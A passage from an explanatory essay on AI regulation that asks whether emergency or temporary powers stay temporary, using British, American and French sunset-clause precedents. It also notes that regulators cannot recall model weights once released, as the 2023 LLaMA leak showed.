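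That would also answer the best argument for Anthropic's approach. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. An official who can halt a product on suspicion can also use that power to punish a company for annoying the president, and the company may never win back its customers if nobody can use its model for six months.

### Whether temporary powers stay temporary

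The four restrictions on AI systems ended within weeks, and in Malaysia the danger was that the regulator lifted the block too early. Companies lose money every day their products are unavailable, and their customers complain. Powers that officials find useful and that most people don't notice have lasted much longer.

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. It was due to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed or replaced it for about 25 years, then passed a permanent law in 2000.

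In the US, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. But the deadlines eventually mattered. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of those two provisions to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That provision lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress renewed it only in a form that ended bulk collection. Both provisions expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

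France has tested an expiry clause on AI. A 2023 law let police use software that searches live camera footage for events such as abandoned bags and sudden crowds. Parliament passed it for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but the trial ran until 31 March 2025. Legislators voted to extend the trial by two years in a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill, and the government put a new extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

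These cases are too few and too well known to show how often temporary powers become permanent. They suggest that an expiry date mainly guarantees another vote, and that legislators tend to renew existing powers unchanged unless new facts have come out, as they had in 2015. A clause that required fresh evidence for each renewal would be stronger than one that only set a date, especially if someone outside the office using the power had to judge that evidence.

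Expiry clauses can also limit restrictions on regulators. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a federal AI law that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to vote again to extend the override. By December, Trahan's revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws.

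### Copies nobody can recall

None of these powers can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and copies can spread even when the developer restricts the release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those people had already saved.

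An emergency order against a downloadable model could still stop the developer from distributing more copies or improved versions. It could also make large hosting companies stop offering the model, which would keep it from many casual users. The people most likely to keep using it would be those with a strong reason to, including criminals.

The MONITOR Act's approval rule could block the release of a downloadable model if it covered the developer, but an American regulator can't withhold approval from a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights abroad. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a head start only until someone publishes an open model that can do the same things.
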